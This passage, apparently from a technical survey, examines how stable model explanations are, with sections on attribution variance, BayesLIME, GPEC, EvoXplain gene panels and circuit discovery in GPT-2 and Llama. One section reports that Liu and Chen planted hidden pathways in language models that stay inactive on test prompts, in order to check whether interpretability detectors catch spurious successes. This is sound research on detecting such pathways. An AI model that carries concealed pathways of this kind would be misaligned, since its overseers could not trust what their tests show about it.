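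The objection doesn't apply if the deployed system itself leaves dropout on. *UAT-LITE* (2026) does this with pretrained language models, using the variation between runs to adjust how they weigh the words in a text. If a system averages its predictions over many thinned networks, they all contribute to the decision. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that, for integrated gradients and some other methods, averaging the networks' explanations gives the explanation of their average prediction. Percentiles don't have this property, so an intersection or union map would still not explain the averaged prediction.

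## What does the spread of explanations tell us about the model?

A spread of explanations depends on what we vary to produce it, so it does not always describe the network that refused Alice. When a bank reruns KernelSHAP on one network, the spread mainly reflects how many feature subsets and background rows the tool used. When the bank also retrains the network, the spread reflects how far the training data determine the reasons for a decision. A spread across similar applicants reflects how sharply the model's behaviour changes from one to the next.

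### Dividing the variance

As in the earlier example with two networks, the total variance of an attribution is the average variance within a model plus the variance between the models' averages. A bank can estimate both parts by training several networks and explaining the same case several times with each. The estimate of the variance between models needs a small correction, because each model's average over a few runs still contains some of the explainer's noise.

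Suppose the bank trains five networks that differ only in their seed and runs the explainer five times on each. For Alice's savings, the runs on one network have an average variance of 0.0004, and the five networks' mean attributions have a variance of 0.0010. Averaging five runs leaves a fifth of the explainer's variance in each mean, so the variance between networks is

$$0.0010-\frac{0.0004}{5}=0.00092$$

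The total variance is 0.00132, and about 70% of it comes from differences between the networks. A single run on a newly trained network would have a standard deviation of 0.036. An exact explainer would lower this only to 0.030, so determinism would help little when comparing explanations before and after retraining.

The estimate is rough because it rests on five networks. If their averages follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the variance between networks is about 0.0003 to 0.008. Running the explainer more times on the same five networks would hardly narrow the interval, so a bank with spare computing time would do better to train more networks. The calculation also assumes that each network gets its own explainer seeds. If all five share the same draws of background rows, any shift that a draw causes equally in every network's attribution cancels out when the networks are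 compared, and the correction subtracts too much.

Hwang and colleagues used five training seeds and five explainer seeds but did not run every combination. Their results show which kind of seed caused more disagreement on each dataset, but not what share of the variance it caused. Running all 25 combinations for the 9,000 borrowers in Give Me Some Credit would have taken about 25 days on their graphics processor.

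The variance between networks has several causes, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* notes that no earlier study had systematically separated their effects. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* uses agreement between models that make the same predictions to measure how consistently an explanation reflects the signal in the data. That seems sensible, but a low score would mean that the data allow several explanations, and the deployed network's own explanation could still be correct for that network.

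### Effort and misfit

BayesLIME reports an uncertainty for each feature's weight and another for the error term, which is the gap between the model's output and a straight-line formula. Slack and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows without limit, the uncertainty about the weights goes to zero, while the error term converges to the formula's misfit to the model.

The reason is visible in the formula for the weights. Their variance is $V\sigma^2$, with

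$$V=\big(Z^{T}\Pi Z+I\big)^{-1}$$

where $Z$ has one row for each altered input, $\Pi$ contains the weights that LIME gives those inputs, and $I$ comes from the assumptions made before seeing any data. Every new row adds to the matrix inside the brackets, so its inverse keeps shrinking. The misfit variance $\sigma^2$ is a property of the model and the neighbourhood, and more draws only measure it more accurately.

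A hypothetical spam filter outputs 1 if an email contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. LIME makes copies of an email, keeping each word half the time. If it weights all the copies equally, the best linear formula gives each of the two words a weight of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25, and misses the filter's output by 0.25 on every copy.

| Copies of the email | Standard deviation of each word's weight | Gap between formula and filter |
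|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The values in the middle column depend on how many times someone ran the model, and anyone can shrink them by running it more. The last column describes how the filter behaves near this email, and shows that it combines the two words in a way that separate weights can't express. The word "free" has no effect without "prize", but a reader who sees only two narrow intervals around 0.5 might conclude that "free" alone gets an email halfway to the spam folder.

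Misfit means something different in KernelSHAP, where the coefficients can be the exact Shapley values even when the formula fits badly, because they are meant to divide credit among the features. A large misfit still shows that features interact, but it is no reason to distrust the values.

The spread across KernelSHAP reruns can also depend on how much computation the tool is given. On the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed in 30% of pairs of runs when the tool used 100 background rows to explain an FT-Transformer. When it used all 313 training rows, the disagreement rounded to zero. The network was the same in both cases, and the tool could evaluate every subset of the eight features, so the disagreement came from the choice of background rows.

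### What a fixed number of draws can reveal

We can learn something about the model from the spread if we know the number of draws. In the loan example with three features, payment history receives −0.10 in every order of arrival, so the standard deviation of a single draw is zero. Savings receives 0.10 in half the orders and 0.20 in the other half, depending on whether loan size arrived before it, so its standard deviation is 0.05. This difference shows that savings interacts with another feature while payment history does not. With 100 independent draws, the standard error for savings falls to 0.005, and multiplying it by the square root of 100 recovers the 0.05 that describes the model.

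Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, looked for such patterns in LIME and KernelSHAP. They used two datasets, one with the medical records of 768 patients for predicting diabetes and an artificial one with 100 features. They measured spread by how much the feature rankings from repeated runs disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Across 1,000 inputs from each dataset, the spread had two peaks, one near zero and one higher. Madaan and colleagues traced the difference to the decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. If two stretches of boundary are about equally far from an input, LIME's random sample of neighbours may cover more of one stretch in one run and more of the other in the next. The two stretches usually have different slopes, so the explanation changes.

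They used this to predict that an explanation will be stable if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. For LIME on the diabetes data, 97% of the inputs that met this condition had a low spread. The lowest figure was 84%, for KernelSHAP on the same data. The cut-off for a low spread was ten times looser on the artificial data (0.2 instead of 0.02), so the results on the two datasets are hard to compare.

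More complicated models also had more variable explanations. Madaan and colleagues scored five diabetes models by the average number of boundary points they found almost as close as the nearest one:

| Model | Average number of close boundary points |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.7 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 4.2 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 7.2 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 21.6 |
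| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 29.8 |

The correlation between this score and the models' average spread was 0.84. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The score is also imperfect. Logistic regression has a flat boundary with a single nearest point, so its count of 3.7 probably reflects the random search for boundary points as much as the model.

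Within a single explanation, the size of a feature's attribution was almost unrelated to how much that attribution varied over 100 runs. The average correlation was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the artificial data. A user therefore can't assume that the top feature's attribution is the most precise, although an error of a given size matters less when the attribution is large.

### Explanations near a winding boundary

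Rerunning an explainer on one input can't show how the explanation would change for a slightly different input. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake and the same predicted diagnosis. If the model's decision boundary is jagged near them, its gradient can make cholesterol the main reason for one patient and sodium the main reason for the other, with no randomness involved.

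Their tool, GPEC, estimates how well the explanations of known cases predict the explanation of a new one. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve through known points and becomes less certain where those points carry little information. For a new case $x^*$, the uncertainty about one feature's attribution is

$$k(x^*,x^*)-k(X,x^*)^{T}\big[K+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}k(X,x^*)$$

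Here $X$ contains the cases already explained, $k$ measures the similarity of two cases, $K$ holds the similarities among the explained cases, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the explainer's reruns. Suppose only one case has been explained, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. If its similarity to the new case is 0.9 and the explainer is deterministic, the uncertainty is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. If the similarity is 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 0.75. At a similarity of 0.9, a random explainer with a variance of 0.1 would raise the uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.26.

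GPEC computes the similarity of two applicants from the shape of the boundary. It samples points on the boundary and measures the distance between them along the boundary. Two boundary points have a similarity of $\exp(-\lambda d)$, where $d$ is that distance and $\lambda$ is a setting. With $\lambda=1$, two points one unit apart on a straight boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary winds, making the path between them three units long, the similarity is 0.05. GPEC then averages these similarities over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to the points near each applicant.

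To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing penalties on complexity, which should give smoother boundaries. The table shows the average uncertainty with no penalty and with the strongest one. The scales differ between tools and datasets, so only the change within each cell is meaningful.

| Dataset | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.037 → 0.037 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
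| Online shoppers | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.031 → 0.031 | 0.098 → 0.093 |
| German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.085 → 0.045 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.236 → 0.078 | 0.025 → 0.008 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| Clothing images | 0.378 → 0.063 | 0.030 → 0.007 | 2.605 → 0.666 |

GPEC's uncertainty fell on all five datasets. BayesSHAP's hardly changed on the three tabular datasets, where the models were boosted trees, but fell by about two-thirds or more on the image datasets, where they were neural networks. Ordinary sampling error can therefore also depend on how smooth a model is, as Madaan and colleagues' results suggest. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the same kind of penalty lowered GPEC's uncertainty only from 0.029 to 0.028.

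The test favours GPEC, because GPEC's formula includes the shape of the boundary and the experiment changed that shape. The result shows that the calculation works as designed. To find out whether people should distrust an explanation with a high GPEC score, we would also need cases where someone knows the right explanation.

### Breaking the model on purpose

If the spread of explanations measures how much an explanation can be trusted, it should grow when we destroy what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and by training another network on shuffled labels, so that it had no real relationship between inputs and labels to learn.

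They compared four ways of producing the spread, using data on California house prices. Besides dropout and ensembles, they tested DropConnect, which switches off individual weights at random, and Flipout, which draws the weights from bell curves fitted during training. The table shows whether the spread rose as expected for two explainers, guided backpropagation and LIME.

| Source of the spread | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
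|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | yes | no | no | yes |
| DropConnect | no | no | no | no |
| Flipout | no | no | no | yes |
| Ensemble | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the ensemble passed every time. Flipout's spread fell as the researchers randomised more of the network's layers, so a user who took a small spread as a sign of reliability would have trusted the explanations more as the network got worse.

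The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble. When another method required changing the network, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye changed only the last layer, while the ensemble's networks could differ in every layer. Dropout or Flipout might have done better if applied throughout the network.

The image experiment used a weaker criterion. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye trained a network with dropout on CIFAR10 and compared the map of the spread before and after the damage, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They counted a fall in similarity as a pass, but similarity can fall because the spread shrinks. With integrated gradients, the example map went almost blank as the weights became random, yet the combination of dropout and integrated gradients still passed. It also passed when the labels were shuffled, although its spread map kept a similarity of 0.894 to the original, compared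 with 0.510 for guided backpropagation.

Random weights can produce a blank map because they can leave a network whose output barely depends on its input, so every run gives every pixel an attribution near zero. Low spread in such a network means there is little to explain. The paper's conclusion that dropout always passes conflicts with its own housing results. The evidence therefore supports ensembles on one small tabular network and leaves dropout uncertain.

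### Ten thousand models of the same tumours

The spread of explanations across models is easier to interpret when a researcher knows exactly what differed between the models. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail used a method called EvoXplain to collect the explanations of many models from one training procedure and examine how they are distributed.

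The models came from 100 ways of dividing the patients into training and test sets. Each division had 100 models, which differed only in the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. For each division, Bensmail chose 200 test patients who were hard for another classifier to classify, explained all 100 models on those patients, and averaged the attributions. SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, so any variation in its explanations within a division came from the penalty.

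Average accuracy was 98.4%, and the models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Their explanations differed much more. The top-50 gene lists from the two ends of the range had a Jaccard overlap of 0.505, so they shared about 34 genes. One gene, HMGCS2, made the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones.

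An earlier version of EvoXplain claimed that retrained models fall into separate "basins" of explanations, but the October 2026 paper no longer does. A clustering program split LIME's explanations into two groups in every division, but it split SHAP's into three groups in 56 divisions, two in 19 and four or more in 25. The explanations changed gradually with the penalty, so the program was dividing a continuous range into groups. Anyone who reports groups of explanations faces the same risk, because clustering programs can return groups even when the data have no gaps.

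The gradual pattern also makes the average explanation hard to interpret. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers, each of whom trained 100 models across a range of penalties, averaged the models' explanations and reported the top 50 genes. For 43 of the researchers, the list combined the genes typical of both ends of the penalty range more fully than any single model's explanation did, so it matched none of the explanations they had averaged.

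The choice of penalty range mattered too. When the simulated researchers moved the centre of their range by a factor of 1,000 and set aside the genes common to all the models, only 2.4 of their top ten candidates stayed the same on average. The spread in this experiment comes mostly from the range of penalties, so a report of the spread is incomplete without that range.

Bensmail trained 100 neural networks for each division, changing only the random seed. LIME's explanations formed a single group in every division. SHAP's explanations formed a second group in 79 divisions, but it contained only two to seven of the 100 networks, and their attributions pointed in roughly the opposite direction from the rest. A summary such as the average similarity (0.857) would not have revealed this second group, because 100 networks that all differed a little could produce the same average.

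The reversed networks were about as accurate as the others, at 98.64% against 98.73%. They may not have reached their decisions for opposite reasons. SHAP explained a raw score for one class, while LIME explained the final probability, which also depends on the other class's score. A network can lower both scores and still raise the probability of a tumour.

Small datasets can produce a spread with no clear centre. Bensmail reconstructed a published search for disease markers and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The averaged list had 50 genes, but the closest single model contained only 23 of them, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 models. The models still disagreed when they were explained on the same patients. This spread is useful because it shows that the patients in the study don't determine which genes a model will use.

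### Spread as a warning sign

Many people hope that a wide spread will flag wrong predictions or inputs unlike the training data. Hill and colleagues offer some direct evidence on unfamiliar inputs. They trained classifiers on two features at a time and mapped each tool's uncertainty across the whole range of inputs. GPEC's uncertainty was higher away from the training cases and near complicated parts of the decision boundary. The maps for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were nearly uniform. Their intervals measure sampling error, and 1,000 draws around an unusual applicant can give as precise an estimate as 1,000 around an ordinary one.

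GPEC's warning about unfamiliar inputs comes mostly from its measure of similarity. A simpler version that ignored the decision boundary and used ordinary distance also reported more uncertainty away from the training cases. A bank that wants to catch unusual applicants could therefore measure their distance from past applicants without using the explainer. The boundary information adds a warning that distance can't provide, about cases where a small change could alter the reasons.

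Doubtful predictions tend to have more variable explanations. Hwang and colleagues found this for predictions near 50%, and Madaan and colleagues found that an input's explanation usually varied less than the explanation at the nearest point on the decision boundary. But the relation is too weak for a bank to use confidence and variability interchangeably. Alice's network was 94% confident, yet her five rankings differed unusually widely. Hwang and colleagues simulated sets of five slightly shuffled rankings for comparison, and only 0.2% of them differed as much as hers. For the median applicant, 68% did.

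For a borrower who is very unlikely to default, sampling error can change the order of small attributions even if the prediction is sound. An alarm based on changes in the top three features would therefore go off for many safe borrowers, but one based on the size of the changes rarely would.

Confidence, boundary shape and a model's overall accuracy are also different from whether a particular prediction is right. A direct test of whether the spread of explanations helps find wrong predictions would rank cases by their spread and count the errors among those at the top. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 borrowers, and the bank reviews the 200 with the widest spread. If it finds 20 errors, the spread was no better than choosing borrowers at random. If it finds 60, the spread is useful, but the bank should still compare that with the number it would have found by reviewing the 200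 borrowers whose predicted probabilities were closest to 50%. Identifying those borrowers requires only the predictions the bank already has, whereas measuring the spread requires several explanations for each borrower.

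## Does a deterministic tool give a stable answer?

A deterministic explainer's answer may still change when someone replaces a few examples, picks another setting or moves to another computer. Rerunning the tool under the same conditions can't show how fragile its answer is. Some of the clearest evidence comes from circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a language model that carries out one behaviour. Two common tools for this search make no random draws, yet they can return very different circuits for the same model.

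### How circuit discovery works

GPT-2 small is an old language model that researchers often use for this work. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave the keys to", it should continue with "Anna". To find the parts responsible, a researcher treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's input, its output and the processing units between them, and the edges carry one node's activity to a later node. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The search then goes as follows:

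1. Run the model on the prompt and on a corrupted copy, such as one with different names, and record the activity on every edge.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give one edge the activity it had on the corrupted copy.
3. Measure how far the output moves, for instance how much the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" falls.
4. Do this for every edge and many prompts, average each edge's effect over the prompts, and keep the strongest edges.

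For an edge $e$, a prompt $x$ and its corrupted copy $x'$, the effect is

$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big)$$

where $M_e$ is the activity on the edge and $Y$ is the measure of the output.

Computing this effect exactly takes two runs for each edge on each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates it by multiplying the change in the edge's activity by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to that activity. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the edges.

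The estimate fails when the output has levelled off. In the earlier example where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP would assign no effect to an edge with that activity. Like integrated gradients, EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several points, in this case between the corrupted prompt and the original. Between 0 and 2 the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

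Once a researcher has fixed the prompts, their corrupted copies and the settings, neither tool needs a random number.

### Changing the examples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much EAP-IG's circuits depend on the examples. They used three standard tasks. The first is the task above, known as indirect object identification (IOI). The second is subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. The third is Greater-Than, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year than the first. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions.

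For each task they made 100 bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original and sampled from it with replacement, so each repeats some examples and omits about 37% of the originals. They ran the full search on every dataset and measured the Jaccard overlap between the edges of each pair of circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and, for every task except agreement, on paraphrased prompts.

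| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | n/a |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | n/a |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | n/a |
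| **Average** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

Two circuits with 20 edges each share about 14 edges at an overlap of 0.56 and about 18 at an overlap of 0.8. On the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. For Llama on IOI, the bootstrap overlaps had a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs of circuits were nearly identical and others had almost nothing in common.

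The experiment used random numbers to choose the examples. Given any one of the 100 datasets, EAP-IG would return the same circuit every time, so the tool has no seed that a researcher could fix to remove the disagreement.

The bootstrap gave the lowest overlap, which is odd because a new dataset should differ from the original at least as much as a resample does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. But the quality of the circuits also differed between the two experiments. On IOI, Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, and on only 15% with new datasets. So the experiments may have differed in something besides the resampling, such as the number of examples. The figures of about 0.8 are probably a better guide to what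 happens when a second team collects its own prompts.

### Why a few examples matter so much

Part of the reason is that an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly for GPT-2 small, without EAP's approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Enough computing power to calculate the effects exactly would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

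Averaging over prompts makes these numbers fairly precise, but the last step of the search either keeps or drops each edge, so a small difference in scores can change the circuit. Suppose two edges compete for the last place in a circuit. Their true average effects are 0.100 and 0.095, and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is about 0.01, twice the gap between them. If the two effects vary independently, a new set of 100 prompts would put the wrong edge ahead about 36% of the time. When two sets of prompts rank the edges differently, each resulting circuit contains one edge that the other lacks, although their scores are almost the same.

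As with lists of features, the overlap measure exaggerates the effect of such near-ties, especially in small circuits. Llama Instruct's IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and replacing one edge out of six lowers the overlap to 0.71. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong edges might reveal a stable core. There are signs of one in the 330 circuits they collected for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than while varying many choices at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the most common one appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. About half of the 464 appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits. A researcher could probably trust the few most frequent edges on this task, but not the list as a whole.

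### Changing the settings

Settings caused the largest disagreements. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on Llama Instruct with the data held fixed. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges and came from a version of EAP-IG that replaces an edge's activity with an average value and adds up the scores over prompts. Two other versions show what happens when the settings change:

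- Replacing the activity with its value on the corrupted prompt, instead of an average, gave a circuit of 16 edges. The overlap was 0.571, which means that all 16 edges were already in the median circuit.
- Making that change and also taking the median score over prompts, instead of the sum, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The overlap fell to 0.086, so only three edges were in both circuits.

Both of those circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, and the median circuit on 19%. The usual test of a circuit therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one over another, but a researcher who read the 10-edge circuit and one who read the 28-edge circuit would explain very differently how the model compares years. On IOI, one version shared only one edge with the median circuit. This is less surprising because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and circuits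 that describe a model badly can easily do so in different ways.

The circuits also depend on how the prompts are corrupted. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent each word. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlaps varied most, relative to the average, at a strength of about 0.2. Results under strong and weak noise measure different things about the model, so this is partly a change in the target quantity. EAP is also no longer deterministic in this setup, because the noise is drawn at random.

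Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one correct circuit. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one of them. A circuit with either copy reproduces the behaviour, and no number of extra prompts will show which copy is the right one. The two edges competing for last place are a different case, because about 3,000 prompts would usually be enough to rank them correctly. Instability is what we would expect if circuits were non-identifiable, but it could also come from too few prompts or from the approximation in EAP. The Greater-Than circuits look more like the case with two copies, since they were equally accurate and nearly disjoint, but one example on one model doesn't prove it.

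### The same code on another graphics processor

Hardware differences can also change the result when the code, data and seed stay the same. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a rare direct check of this. It studies interventions that change a model's internal activity to change its answer, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in that activity. If swapping the activity along this direction switches the model's answer from "he" to "she", researchers may conclude that the model stores gender there.

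Liu and Chen wanted to know how often such an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. Switching the pathways off afterwards shows whether a success depended on them. Liu and Chen then tested how well several detectors could identify the successes that depended on hidden pathways. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks one of these successes above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

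Liu and Chen ran one GPT-2 configuration on two graphics processors with the same code, settings and seed. One detector scored 0.72 on the first, which is fairly useful, and 0.51 on the second, which is useless. Their own detector fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Successes that depended on a hidden pathway fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. Scores on an easier task, which covered all interventions and not just the successful ones, changed by at most 0.05.

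Processors rounded sums differently even though the seed fixed the random draws. Liu and Chen trace the differences in results to DAS training and to a matrix calculation that supplies some of the directions. Training probably magnifies tiny differences because each of its 150 steps starts from the result of the previous one. EAP involves no such training, so its scores should vary much less between machines, though a rounding difference could still swap the ranking of two edges with nearly equal scores. Because their results differed between machines, Liu and Chen reported only averages over many configurations.

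### Adding random draws to gain stability

A tool can become more stable by using more randomness. SmoothGrad, a method designed for image classifiers, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and averages their gradients:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of copies and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$.

Suppose a model takes one number and outputs its distance from zero. The gradient is 1 at an input of 0.01 and −1 at −0.01, so a deterministic explainer that reports the gradient gives opposite explanations for two almost identical inputs. An explainer could instead add random noise to many copies of each input and average their gradients. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 54% of the copies of the first input land above zero and 46% below, so the average gradient is 0.08 for the first input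 and, by symmetry, −0.08 for the second.

With SmoothGrad, reruns no longer agree exactly. With 50 copies, the average has a standard error of 0.14, larger than the 0.08 it estimates, and reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 copies. SmoothGrad also estimates the average slope over the neighbourhood, which is 0.08, rather than the slope at the input 0.01, which is 1. Which is better depends on whether the user wants to know about this exact input or about inputs like it.

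Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply a similar idea to the examples used for circuit discovery. Their program deletes each example with probability $p$, runs an ordinary discovery tool on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote on every component, which can be an edge or a unit of the network. With a threshold $\tau$, the program decides as follows:

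- If a component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, it goes into the final circuit.
- If it is missing from more than a share $\tau$, the program rules it out.
- Otherwise the program abstains, and the component stays out of the final circuit.

With $\tau=0.95$, the program accepts a component that appears in 990 of the 1,000 circuits but not one that appears in 700. It requires well over 950 appearances because 1,000 runs only estimate the true share of circuits that contain the component.

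The benefit of this procedure is a guarantee. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and the guarantee covers any combination of up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. For $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, the fraction is 5.67, so $r$ is 5.

If someone replaces five examples and the program makes the same deletions as before, the chance that it deletes all five is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. In those runs the discovery tool receives the same data and returns the same circuit, so at most 41% of the votes can change. A component with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54%, which is still a majority. With six replacements, up to 47% of the votes could change, and the component might be left with 48%.

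*Certified Circuits* states that the final circuit stays the same after up to $r$ edits, but the proof shows only that each component keeps its majority. A component that drops from 95% to 54% keeps its majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so a new run would leave it out. The proof therefore guarantees that a new run won't reverse a firm decision, but not that it will return the same list.

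### What the certified circuits achieved

Anani and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. For the classifier ResNet-101, they built a separate circuit for each of 100 kinds of object, using 50 photographs of each. They compared their method with a single run of the same discovery tool on all the examples.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Share of network, ordinary | Share of network, certified |
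|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (deliberately hard photographs) | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

On Greater-Than, the certified circuit has about 325 edges instead of 1,300 and still answers every prompt correctly. Image circuits that kept every component with a simple majority of the votes also beat the ordinary ones, but by less, so the strict threshold helps beyond the effect of averaging. But on a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, the best accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points.

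The accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. The full network recognises only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, while the certified circuits score 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails isn't a faithful description of the network. The test is also easy to pass, because the crocodile circuit receives only pictures of crocodiles and would score 100% by answering "crocodile" to everything. Anani and colleagues found that the discarded components often responded to things that appear alongside the object, such as the wrist under a watch. That is better evidence that the vote removes accidental features, although the network may well rely on those features.

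Anani and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with 40 different seeds. The circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average, and by more than 0.95 even for the ten least stable kinds of object. They present this as an answer to the seed-level instability that Méloux and colleagues found, but Méloux and colleagues had varied the data, the settings and the noise in the prompts. The ordinary discovery tool needs no seed and would return the same circuit every time on fixed data, so the 0.973 measures the small variation that the random deletions introduced. More relevantly, when Anani and colleagues repeated the search on a different kind of photograph, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did.

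Finding one ordinary circuit took about 1.0 seconds and a certified one 2.4 seconds. The certified circuit took little extra time because the program scores each photograph once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 runs. Rerunning the full search each time would have taken 17 minutes.

The guarantee was narrow for images. With $p=0.6$ it covered only one edit to a set of 50 photographs, whereas a bootstrap resample leaves out about 18 of them. A larger $p$ covers more edits but gives each run less data. For some of the language tasks, Anani and colleagues raised $p$ to 0.99, which covered 42 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. At that rate a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none. Such a guarantee mostly reflects how well circuits found from one or two prompts agree.

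Whatever the value of $r$, the guarantee does not cover a retrained model or a change in settings. A researcher could certify one Greater-Than circuit with the corrupted-prompt setting and another with the average-value setting, and each would have its own guarantee even if the two circuits shared few edges.

### A random method with steady scores

A circuit discovery method can use random draws at every step without giving erratic results on reruns. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which learns a ranking of a model's components by trial and error. At each training step, the method picks a random example and a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's behaviour.

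They trained it with three seeds on 12 combinations of model and task. The main score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives as the circuit grows, averaged over circuit sizes. It was usually between 1.5 and 2.8, and in nine of the 12 cases its standard deviation across seeds was about 0.03 or less. The other three all used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions. The score varied most on a set of hard science questions, where it averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43. The seed behind the paper's main results scored 2.99 there, which overstates how well the method does on that task, since the other two seeds must have averaged about 2.26.

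These figures measure how well the rankings performed, not whether the rankings were the same. On Greater-Than, two circuits with three edges in common disagreed with the model almost equally often. Three seeds could also produce three different rankings with the same score. To check whether the rankings match, Arora and colleagues would need to compare the top components from each seed directly. The steady scores still show that random training need not make a method's performance unpredictable, at least on the simpler tasks.

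### Stable and wrong

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested thousands of spots in its brain separately, and by chance a few seemed to respond. Anyone who repeated the same analysis on the same scan would have found the same spots, because the mistake was in the statistics, not in a random step.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Portet, Peyrard and a fourth researcher, argues that tools for explaining AI have a similar problem. It calls explanations "dead salmons" when they look valid but don't reflect what the model computes. Circuit discovery has many chances to produce such explanations. If a researcher tested each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately, with a 1% chance of a false positive each time, about 325 edges would pass even if none of them mattered.

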